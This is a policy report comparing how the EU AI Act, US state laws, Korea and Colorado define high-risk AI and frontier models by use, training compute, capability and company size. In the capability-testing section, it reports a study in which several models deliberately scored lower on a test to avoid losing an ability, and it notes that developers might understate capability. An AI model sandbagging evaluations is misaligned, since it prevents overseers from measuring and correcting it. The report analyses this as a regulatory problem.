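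Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use. The Commission's more precise draft guidelines place software that organises CVs in a searchable database within the listed use but exempt it. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, apparently by mistake. A provider could sensibly cite both conditions, since the Commission accepts that one task can meet both. Copying a person's job titles into a new layout uses personal data but evaluates nobody, so the software does not profile anyone. The first version is not high-risk, but its provider must document the assessment and register the system.

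The provider might go further and argue that the tool is not on the list at all, so it would not have to register it. The Commission lends this argument some support, since it also says that software which only displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the list. The database's search function could also be disputed. A search that returns every CV containing the word "welding" only helps recruiters find CVs, but one that puts the strongest applicants first ranks them. Even an exempt tool can harm applicants. If the software drops a foreign qualification it does not recognise, the applicant may lose an interview, although the provider never intended the system to assess anyone.

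The second version ranks applicants from best to worst for employers. The European Commission classifies a very similar product as high-risk, even though recruiters can override its rankings. Ranking involves a value judgement, so it is not a narrow procedural task. It also evaluates each applicant specifically, so it is not merely preparatory. The two remaining conditions do not apply either, because no human has completed an assessment for the software to improve or compare with earlier ones.

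The Commission's test is whether the system appreciably influences the process. The order in which a tired recruiter reads 200 applications is likely to do so, even if recruiters still read every CV and make their own decisions, as the provider will probably argue. A better argument would be that the tool sorts by one plain fact, such as years of experience. But the Commission finds in its draft that no exception applies in a similar case, where recruiters enter criteria including years of experience and the system produces a shortlist. Sorting by arrival time would be easier to defend.

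The third version predicts each applicant's reliability and future performance from their career history and social media, then ranks applicants by those predictions. This is profiling, so the provider cannot use the exception, no matter how little the ranking affects the employer's choice. The Commission reaches the same conclusion in the draft about a system that searches applicants' backgrounds and gives each applicant a risk score.

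The second and third versions are more alike than they seem. Software that ranks people by their suitability for a job ordinarily has to use personal data to evaluate their ability to do it, which already fits the definition of profiling. Both versions are high-risk either way. Whether the software profiles people matters more for the first version, because if its provider added a label for "leadership potential" to each reformatted CV, the software would lose its exemption even if no employer ever sorted applicants by the label.

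A tool that helps a jobseeker tailor a CV to a vacancy, or ranks vacancies for them, is not high-risk if only the jobseeker sees the recommendations. But the Commission regards a similar system as high-risk when an employment agency uses it to match jobseekers with vacancies.

Such doubts seem to be common. *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, published in 2023 by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, sorted 106 AI systems used in businesses. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%, so the true high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were concentrated in areas that included employment, critical infrastructure and product safety. The sample was not representative of all AI systems, and the study used drafts of the Act that predated the final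 exception, the Omnibus and the Commission's guidelines. These may have settled some of the unclear cases, but the Commission's inconsistency over reformatted CVs suggests that others remain.

### The new dates

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators justified the delay by saying that national authorities were not ready and that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those standards has been published. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards will not postpone them automatically.

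Systems already in use get a further advantage, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The vendor of the ranking tool could therefore launch in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties that a competitor launching the same product in December would have to meet. But software rarely stays unchanged for long, and the vendor would have to decide whether replacing the tool's language model was a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody alters them.

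### Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar category, "high-impact AI". It covers systems that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, safety or basic rights and that operate in certain fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, hiring and loans. The EU lists uses and lets providers argue that a listed system is not high-risk, whereas Korea makes the possible effect on people part of the definition. The reformatting tool would probably fall outside the Korean category because it does not judge applicants. Both ranking tools would probably fall within it, and profiling has no special role. As in the EU, companies classify their own systems, but Korean companies can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. EU providers can put questions to regulators and a Commission help desk, but the EU Act gives them no equivalent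 ruling to rely on.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act classed a system as high-risk if, "when deployed", it made or was a substantial factor in making a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. The provider's description of the product mattered less than it does in Europe. Like the EU, Colorado excluded narrow procedural tasks, so its law would have covered the ranking tools but not the reformatting tool.

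The state legislature postponed that law and then replaced it in 2026, before its main duties took effect, with rules on automated decision-making technology. The new rules drop the "high-risk" label but keep much the same boundary, covering technology that materially influences a consequential decision. Companies inside that boundary now have considerably lighter duties. The general duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination is gone, and the rules rely largely on telling people about the technology's use and giving them a way to challenge an unfavourable result.

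### General-purpose AI and a list of uses

A recruitment product has an obvious purpose, but a general assistant can be used to rewrite a menu or rank job applicants. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that generative AI fits poorly into a law based on intended purposes, because users decide what the system is for and the provider cannot foresee every context. They proposed treating such systems as a separate category.

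In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer accepted some minimum duties for all large models, but argued that regulation should mainly address concrete high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model itself. They reasoned that a model's developer can hardly prepare for every possible application, and that most applications are harmless. After heavy lobbying over general-purpose AI in 2023, the final Act partly adopted both positions by keeping the list of high-risk uses for systems and adding separate duties for general-purpose models.

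The European Commission tries in its draft to apply the list to general assistants as well. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, and the assistant will be high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service will not help a provider whose advertisements show the assistant choosing between job applicants. This closes a loophole, but the Commission gives particular weight to whether a high-risk use is feasible and reasonably foreseeable, whereas the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as outside the intended purpose. A provider could argue in court that the Commission has merged two concepts the legislators kept separate.

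Most large providers will presumably write clear and consistent exclusions, and responsibility can then move to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that sets up a general assistant to rank applicants could therefore have to produce technical documentation for software it did not make. The Omnibus strengthened the original provider's duty to help in such cases with documents, warnings about known limitations and access for testing. But it exempted providers that have clearly specified that their system is not to become high-risk, so the exclusion that keeps a provider out of the category also frees it from helping a customer that ignores it. Another part of Article 25 requires suppliers of AI used in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information they will provide,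 and lawyers will have to work out how this requirement fits with the exemption.

It is also unclear when a customer's use of an assistant amounts to a change of purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that question. A company that builds a recruitment service around an assistant has probably changed its purpose, but a manager who once pastes twelve CVs into a chat window may not have, and may never have heard of Article 25. Regulators would also find the manager's case hard to detect, since the assistant's provider excluded the use, the employer registered nothing and the rejected applicants have no way of knowing that the manager used an assistant.

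## Drawing the line by training compute: frontier models

General assistants don't fit well into a list of uses, so legislators who wanted to cover the most powerful models looked for a property of the models themselves. Most chose training compute, which a developer can estimate before training and a regulator can check afterwards against the company's hardware and how long it ran.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study written by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the fullest defence of this choice. Language models trained with more compute predict text better, and the improvement is regular enough for researchers to describe it with scaling laws. Compute also costs money, so a threshold based on it falls mainly on companies that can afford to comply. Erben and colleagues concede that compute predicts any one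 ability much less reliably. A regulator who learns that a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train can guess roughly how it ranks among models of its time, but not whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

### The numbers in each law

The American threshold started with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training*. The order is no longer in force, but California, New York and Illinois all use the same figure in their frontier laws. EU legislators chose a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

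| Instrument | Training compute | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | More than 10^26 | Developers had to report to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities |
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | More than 10^23 | Indication that a model is general-purpose at all |
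| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | The model is a frontier model |

Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half. They suppose that EU legislators picked 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the time. If so, the threshold was already becoming outdated when the Act came into force.

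The third figure, 10^23, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Act itself defines a general-purpose model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform. The Commission will normally regard a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. To set the figure, the Commission started from a remark in the Act's recitals that models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should count as general. It then estimated the compute used to train eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23.

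The Commission's consultation working paper had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its original reference models were unrepresentative because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

When the 10^23 marker and the definition conflict, the definition prevails. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets the marker because it produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A smaller model that misses the marker is still general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks. Only general-purpose models can have systemic risk in the Act's sense, so the 10^25 presumption would not apply to a weather model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations.

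These guidelines date from July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10^23 marker, so the year is probably a mistake and not a sign of a revision. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the Act. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

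### Two ways to count

The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a model processes one token, it performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from the token, the training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens:

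6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

The second method starts from the hardware. Suppose the developer trained this model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, which is close to the rating of Nvidia's H100 chip in the number format developers commonly use. Chips never reach their peak in practice, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of it. At 40%, over 52 days of 86,400 seconds each:

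10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (52 × 86,400) ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 operations

The model is above the European threshold, so its provider has to notify the Commission, report the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it was calculated. The model has 18% of the compute it would need to count as a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to run the same 10,000 chips for 289 days, or almost 56,000 such chips for 52 days.

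The short formula is more accurate than it looks. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the few large models whose developer published the details, it gives 3.8 × 10^25, while a calculation that accounts for the length of the training documents gives 4.06 × 10^25. The formula needs adjusting for "mixture-of-experts" models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, because only the active parameters count. A model with a trillion parameters, 200 billion of them active for each token, would therefore have the same legal position as the model above if it trained on the same amount of text.

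When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together. If one method gives 0.9 × 10^25 and the other 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.06 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

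The European Commission did not take up this advice. Providers may use either method, or another one, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. In the example, a provider with good reasons to trust the first method could report 0.9 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 0.8 × 10^25 may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. Few developers will end up that close to the threshold by accident, but the margin matters most to those who plan a run to finish just below it.

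The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Halving the number of digits a chip handles roughly doubles its speed, so a developer that switches to a coarser format finishes training sooner but doesn't lower its count. Methods that replace most multiplications with very simple binary operations are harder to count. For these, Erben and colleagues suggest cutting the six in the formula to as little as 0.16, which would reduce the count for the 200-billion-parameter model to 4.8 × 10^23. But they derived the 0.16 from energy savings, and using less energy per operation doesn't necessarily mean performing fewer operations. California also counts whole-number operations, which leaves less room to argue for a lower count.

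Checking a declared figure is easier than finding a training run that nobody declared. A regulator can ask for both estimates and look into a large gap between them, or investigate a model that performs far better than others with the same declared compute. To find hidden runs, Erben and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers, keeping a register of large computing clusters and making cloud companies identify their biggest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They doubt that the AI Act gives the Commission the authority to require these customer checks. A company also cannot easily conceal a cluster as large as the 16,384 chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

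### What counts as training

Under the Act's recitals, the total includes work intended to improve a model before deployment, such as the main training run, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples that an AI model wrote). The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, apart from a list of exceptions. The invented figures below show how the rule works for a company whose main training run is well under 10^25.

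| Activity | Operations | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private training examples, including those later thrown away | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Failed experiments that only taught the engineers something | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Training an older model whose answers served as examples | 5.0 × 10^25 | No |

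The counted total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the presumption applies even though no single activity exceeds the threshold. Excluding evaluations seems sensible, because counting them would give a developer near the threshold a reason to test less.

Discarded examples count because the company had to produce them to select the good ones. If a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and the company trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

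The same experts would still exclude most synthetic data, because other developers can reuse it and auditors can rarely tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the Act's recitals favor counting it. The Commission compromised by counting synthetic data only if it is not publicly accessible. The company in the table could apparently publish its synthetic examples, subtract 1.5 × 10^24 from its total and fall below the threshold, at 9.0 × 10^24, without changing its model.

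The Commission uses a narrower count for the much lower 10^23 marker, covering only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. A drafter who adopts both numbers therefore needs both definitions of training compute.

The count also continues after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations and keeps improving it has to track the total and notify the Commission when it expects to pass 10^25.

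### When another company modifies the model

Many businesses adapt models that others built, and treating each business as the developer of a new model would overwhelm small firms and regulators. The European Commission therefore treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute.

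For the 200-billion-parameter model, a third is 6 × 10^24 operations. A bank that fine-tunes the model on its customer correspondence will use far less. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's own supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learns from example answers, took about 1% of its pre-training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test today and describes the test as forward-looking.

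A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A company that uses 4 × 10^24 operations to modify the 200-billion-parameter model therefore stays a customer if it knows that model's training compute, but becomes a provider if it does not.

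A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has documentation and copyright duties only for the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models.

The relative test leaves a gap just under 10^25. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the second company is below its one-third limit of 3 × 10^24, and the first does not have to count work that others did independently. Apparently neither has to notify. SB 53 has no such fraction. It counts only the computing power that a company itself uses or intends to use, so a firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model should fall outside the law.

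### How many models cross each line

Around the time the European guidelines appeared, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Even this larger group is small enough for an agency to list by name. Most of these models fall far short of the stricter line, which is a hundred times higher.

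Forecasts for 10^25 are much less certain. Using Epoch's data, Erben and colleagues projected how many models would have passed that line by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models across the three dates. A regulator who hired enough evaluators for the low end would have far too few for the high end. The uncertainty is partly due to developers often not publishing their training compute, which means Epoch's database relies partly on estimates.

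The study recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, on the grounds that the lower figure would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission could make this change by delegated act, and companies have their own reasons to want it. Erben and colleagues would set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review it twice a year. This argument is largely about how many models officials can examine properly. It does not establish that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is safe, and the experts themselves say that the link between capability and systemic risk is poorly understood.

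They also point out that drafters of a compute threshold must choose between covering every model above a given ability and covering only the leading models. Covering every such model means lowering the threshold as better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach that ability, while covering only the leading models means raising it as their developers use more compute. The EU Act's moving benchmark for high-impact capabilities suggests the second aim, but a threshold fixed at 10^25 won't achieve either aim for long.

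### How compute drifts from capability

Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 by one that took 10^25, and in 2027 by one that took 5 × 10^24 and carried no presumption. Developers have usually used such gains to train more capable models rather than to cut costs, so compute is still a useful guide to which developers are ahead. But the same gains mean that a model trained with a fixed amount of compute is more capable each year.

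Training after the main run makes the problem worse because it can improve a model with little extra compute. The Allen Institute for AI published the details of one such step, in which it trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers. By Erben and colleagues' estimate, this step took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised the model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was small, but they warn that such methods can sharpen particular skills that matter for systemic risk. They also cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data, raising its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Small models improved in this way still seem to lack the broader reasoning of large ones.

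OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known sign that training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability at the frontier. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2025, but it reportedly used less training compute. The comparison relies on outside estimates and covers one decision by one company, but it shows that ranking models by compute can put two successive models from the same developer in the wrong order of capability.

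Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, weakens the link between compute and ability more directly. The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill without repeating the teacher's training. Under the Commission's guidelines, the operations that produce private examples for the student count toward its training compute, but the compute used to train the teacher does not. A student that needs 5 × 10^24 operations therefore falls below the European threshold even if its teacher took ten times as many.

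The position is less clear when the same company makes both models. The European Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries of a "model", and it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle. An official could therefore argue that the student is a continuation of the teacher and shares its classification. The provider would answer that the Commission expressly excludes the teacher's compute, even when the same model is both teacher and student. The official's argument would not apply to a rival company that distils the teacher without permission.

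The third source of drift is the computation a model does when it answers. A developer can have the model write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and keep the best. The 200-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so a plain 500-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14. Making 20 attempts with 50,000 tokens of reasoning each takes about 4 × 10^17, or 2,000 times as much. The extra computation may produce a far better answer, but it doesn't change the model's training compute or its legal category.

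Ansari surveyed the EU Act, the revoked US order and the British code of practice, and found that none of them deals with the computing a model does while answering. He suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. The hundredfold difference is an illustration, and the real ratio surely varies by task, since extra attempts help most where someone can check which answer is right. Ansari also points out that much of an AI agent's ability comes from the software around the model, such as its tools and memory, which training compute does not reflect either.

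### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this, but reply that a threshold only has to pick out models worth a closer look, which officials can then study by other means. Ansari, despite his criticism, also regards training compute as a useful first screen. Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a model below it. No other measure they examined could be both estimated before training and checked by outsiders while also being as closely tied to the resources that only leading developers have.

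This reply is stronger in Europe than in California, New York and Illinois, where no official can add a model that falls below the threshold. But the American laws do less harm when they cover too many models, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

The filter would fail if leading developers stopped training larger models and kept improving the same ones with additional training that used little compute. Capabilities could then rise while total compute barely changed, and a threshold low enough to include the improved models would also cover many ordinary ones. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025, but they had already noted one shift in that direction. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, compared with their estimate of about 1% for the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B.

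### Rebutting the European presumption

A compute threshold that covers harmless models needs a way to exempt them. In the EU, a provider can file a rebuttal with its notification. According to the European Commission, the rebuttal succeeds only if its arguments are substantiated enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider should submit its benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not complete. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on the model's abilities, including its size, design, training data, expected use of tools and the length of text it can handle. Officials will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. At 1.8 × 10^25, the 200-billion-parameter model is not far above it, and its provider would have a reasonable case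 if the model scored well behind the current leaders.

In the Commission's view, safeguards do not remove a model's systemic risk, even if the provider shows that the model refuses every request about biological weapons and that the accounts of users who kept trying have been blocked. The Commission treats safeguards as ways of meeting the duties that follow from that risk. This rules out most arguments that a model is very capable but safe, so providers are left to argue mainly about capability.

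The two-week deadline for notification can fall before training starts, so a provider may have to argue from predictions about a model that does not exist yet. If the finished model is substantially better than predicted, the provider must notify again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

The Commission sends the provider a draft decision before rejecting its arguments, and the provider has a right to respond and to see its file. The provider must keep complying with its duties during the procedure. If it wins, its duties end the day it learns of the decision, so the procedure helps a company less when its main expense is the first round of risk assessment.

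The Act allows a rebuttal to succeed only "exceptionally", which suggests that legislators expected few to do so. But the Commission says "most advanced" is not a fixed level of ability and expects the standard to rise as models improve. If the threshold stays at 10^25 while the leading models move further ahead, a growing share of the models just above it will have a good argument for exemption, and the Commission will have to decide each case individually. It can also designate an exempted model again later, under a separate list of criteria, if the model's capabilities or impact turn out to be greater than its provider claimed.

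## Drawing the line by capability or company size

Disputes over the European presumption are mostly about what a model can do, so a legislature might prefer to define the category by capability instead of compute. It could also regulate companies above a certain size, or use training cost or the number of users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, compares all these options.

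### Fixed and relative capability

A fixed capability test covers any model that can do a particular dangerous thing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 included one alongside its compute threshold. Besides help with biological weapons, its definition covered automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Anyone drafting such a test has to decide who receives the model's help, how much help counts and what that person could have done without the model. For weapons, the order specified "non-experts" and "substantially", but it didn't specify what those people could have done without the model.

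A fixed test can also be based on general performance. The May 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, covered models trained with enough compute that their developers could expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Specifying 2024 kept the level fixed, so a company that reached it in 2030 with a tenth of the compute would have come under the law, probably along with many others.

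A relative test compares a model with the best ones of its time. Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, used a narrower definition when it announced its formation in 2023, covering only models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. The definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

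Suppose one company releases the best model on the market in January, a second company equals it in March, and a third releases a model in June that is eight months behind the leading models. The EU's definition covers the first two models. Read literally, the Forum's covers only the January model, because the March model matches it but doesn't exceed it. Brundage and colleagues' definition covers all three. A drafter who adopted this last definition would have to say whether its one-year period starts when the leading models first reach a given level or when they pass it.

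The January model stops meeting the EU's definition once somebody releases a clearly better one, even though it can still do everything it could before. If the legislature was worried about help with pathogens, this is a poor reason to exempt the model. A fixed test avoids the problem, but the number of models it covers keeps growing. Maldonado makes this complaint about the fixed compute threshold in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, citing Epoch AI's projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. She wants a capability-based definition that officials update regularly to keep the category small.

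A better argument for relative tests is that regulators understand the newest models least. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this idea with the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which treats a chemical as new, and requires a licence to make it, unless it is on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. Similarly, a model would leave the frontier category once officials understood its abilities and risks well enough. But this only justifies close attention to new models, so regulators also need a fixed test for older models they know to be dangerous.

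Relative tests also make a company's legal position depend on its competitors, and people disagree about who the leaders are. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven models as frontier in May 2026, each from a different company, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mistral Large 3. The seven were probably not equally capable, so a judge who took "most advanced" to mean the best one or two would leave out some of those companies. Unreleased models probably don't raise the European standard, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

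### Designating a model below the compute threshold

In the EU, training a model with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. A model with those capabilities is in the systemic-risk class whatever its compute. Under the wording of Articles 51 and 52, a provider whose model matches the most advanced ones with only 6 × 10^24 operations therefore has to notify the Commission too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less clear. There, the Commission tells providers to report models with systemic risk, but calls this route the "compute threshold condition" and explains the two-week deadline only for models that reach the threshold. A provider below the threshold could easily conclude that the deadline did not apply to it.

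Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission reach models like this one by designating any model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel set up under the Act. It must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII. The first four, as listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute (or the estimated cost, time or energy of training) and the kinds of input and output. The other three are the results of capability tests, the number of end users and the model's reach in the European market, one marker of which is having 10,000 registered business users.

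No criterion has a fixed weight. Recital 111 of the Act provides for an overall assessment, and the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission could therefore designate a distilled model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations because it can work for hours without supervision, and not designate a somewhat larger one that only answers questions. This flexibility helps the Commission cover models that compute thresholds miss, but developers cannot tell in advance whether their models will be designated.

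It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a widely used model of ordinary ability. Article 51 allows designation for "capabilities or an impact", and the recital treats reach as a separate ground. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A provider with 20,000 business customers and a mediocre model would rely on that definition to contest designation, and the Court of Justice might have to decide which passage prevails.

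The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in the class, so a company's customers and competitors can see whether its models are on it. Outsiders can't easily predict which models will be listed, though, because the Act names no benchmark (a standard set of tasks or questions for measuring models). The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act. To inform this work, its Joint Research Centre (2025) published six studies by outside experts, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and a study of reach.

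### Testing what a model can do

A benchmark named in a law could be obsolete within months. In November 2023 Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of very hard science questions on which experts in the relevant field scored 65% and the best GPT-4 setup scored 39%. Ten months later, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored the experts OpenAI had recruited to take the test. A law that set its threshold at the experts' score would have covered almost no models in 2023 and would cover a great many now.

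Relative tests fail differently when this happens. Once ten models all score between 96% and 98%, they all appear to match the state of the art. In the EU, a provider trying to rebut the presumption would lose its most obvious evidence, even if its model were clearly worse at harder tasks the benchmark left out.

Scores can also be too low, because a developer that wants to keep its model out of a legal category has a reason to test it without tools, with little time to reason, or with prompts that bring out poor answers. Volkswagen did something comparable with its diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

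An AI model might lower its own score without any instruction from its developer. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test along with documents stating that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of their arithmetical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and o1 scored lower than when a high score had no such consequence. The researchers designed the situation to see whether this could happen, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary testing. But a legal capability threshold also gives a high score consequences for the model, and a model could learn about the threshold from its training data.

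Drafters can reduce these problems. The 2023 order covered models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, so a model could be covered even if it scored poorly before modification. A statute could define capability as what skilled testers can get a model to do when they have tools, time and permission to train it further, and let the regulator choose unpublished tasks. Bommasani and colleagues think that testing by the American and British government institutes may provide some guidance on which evaluations to trust. Capability testing takes expertise and cannot begin until the model exists, so it can control a model's release but is of little use for regulating the first training run.

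### Company size

A company's revenue is much easier to measure. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The California Department of Technology quotes the definition's purpose as reaching "well-resourced" developers. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding the threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

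Revenue is an imperfect measure of resources, however. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion within months, before it had a product to sell. Such a company could train a frontier model without being "large" under Californian law. Because the law uses the preceding year's revenue, companies that grow quickly also take on the duties later. A developer with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become large until January 2028.

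Bommasani and colleagues doubt that company size works as a trigger for regulating AI, though it can be sensible in other fields. American law supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely, and there size is part of the danger because the failure of a very large bank can damage the whole economy. In AI, they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model, and note that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small by measures such as number of employees. A general size test would also cover a huge retailer that was only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this last problem by applying its revenue test only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

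Some scholars argue for regulating the company instead of the model for reasons unrelated to the company's ability to pay. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying rules to companies based on criteria such as their total spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a developer works, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally, and that a law centred on individual models handles this badly. A spending threshold would also cover a developer that improves its models through many small training runs, none of them near a compute threshold.

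Critics reply that a spending threshold has the DeepSeek problem too. It misses a dangerous model that was cheap to develop, and it may cover a company that spends billions on AI for warehouses or advertising unless the statute defines which research counts. Writing that definition could be as hard as defining a frontier model.

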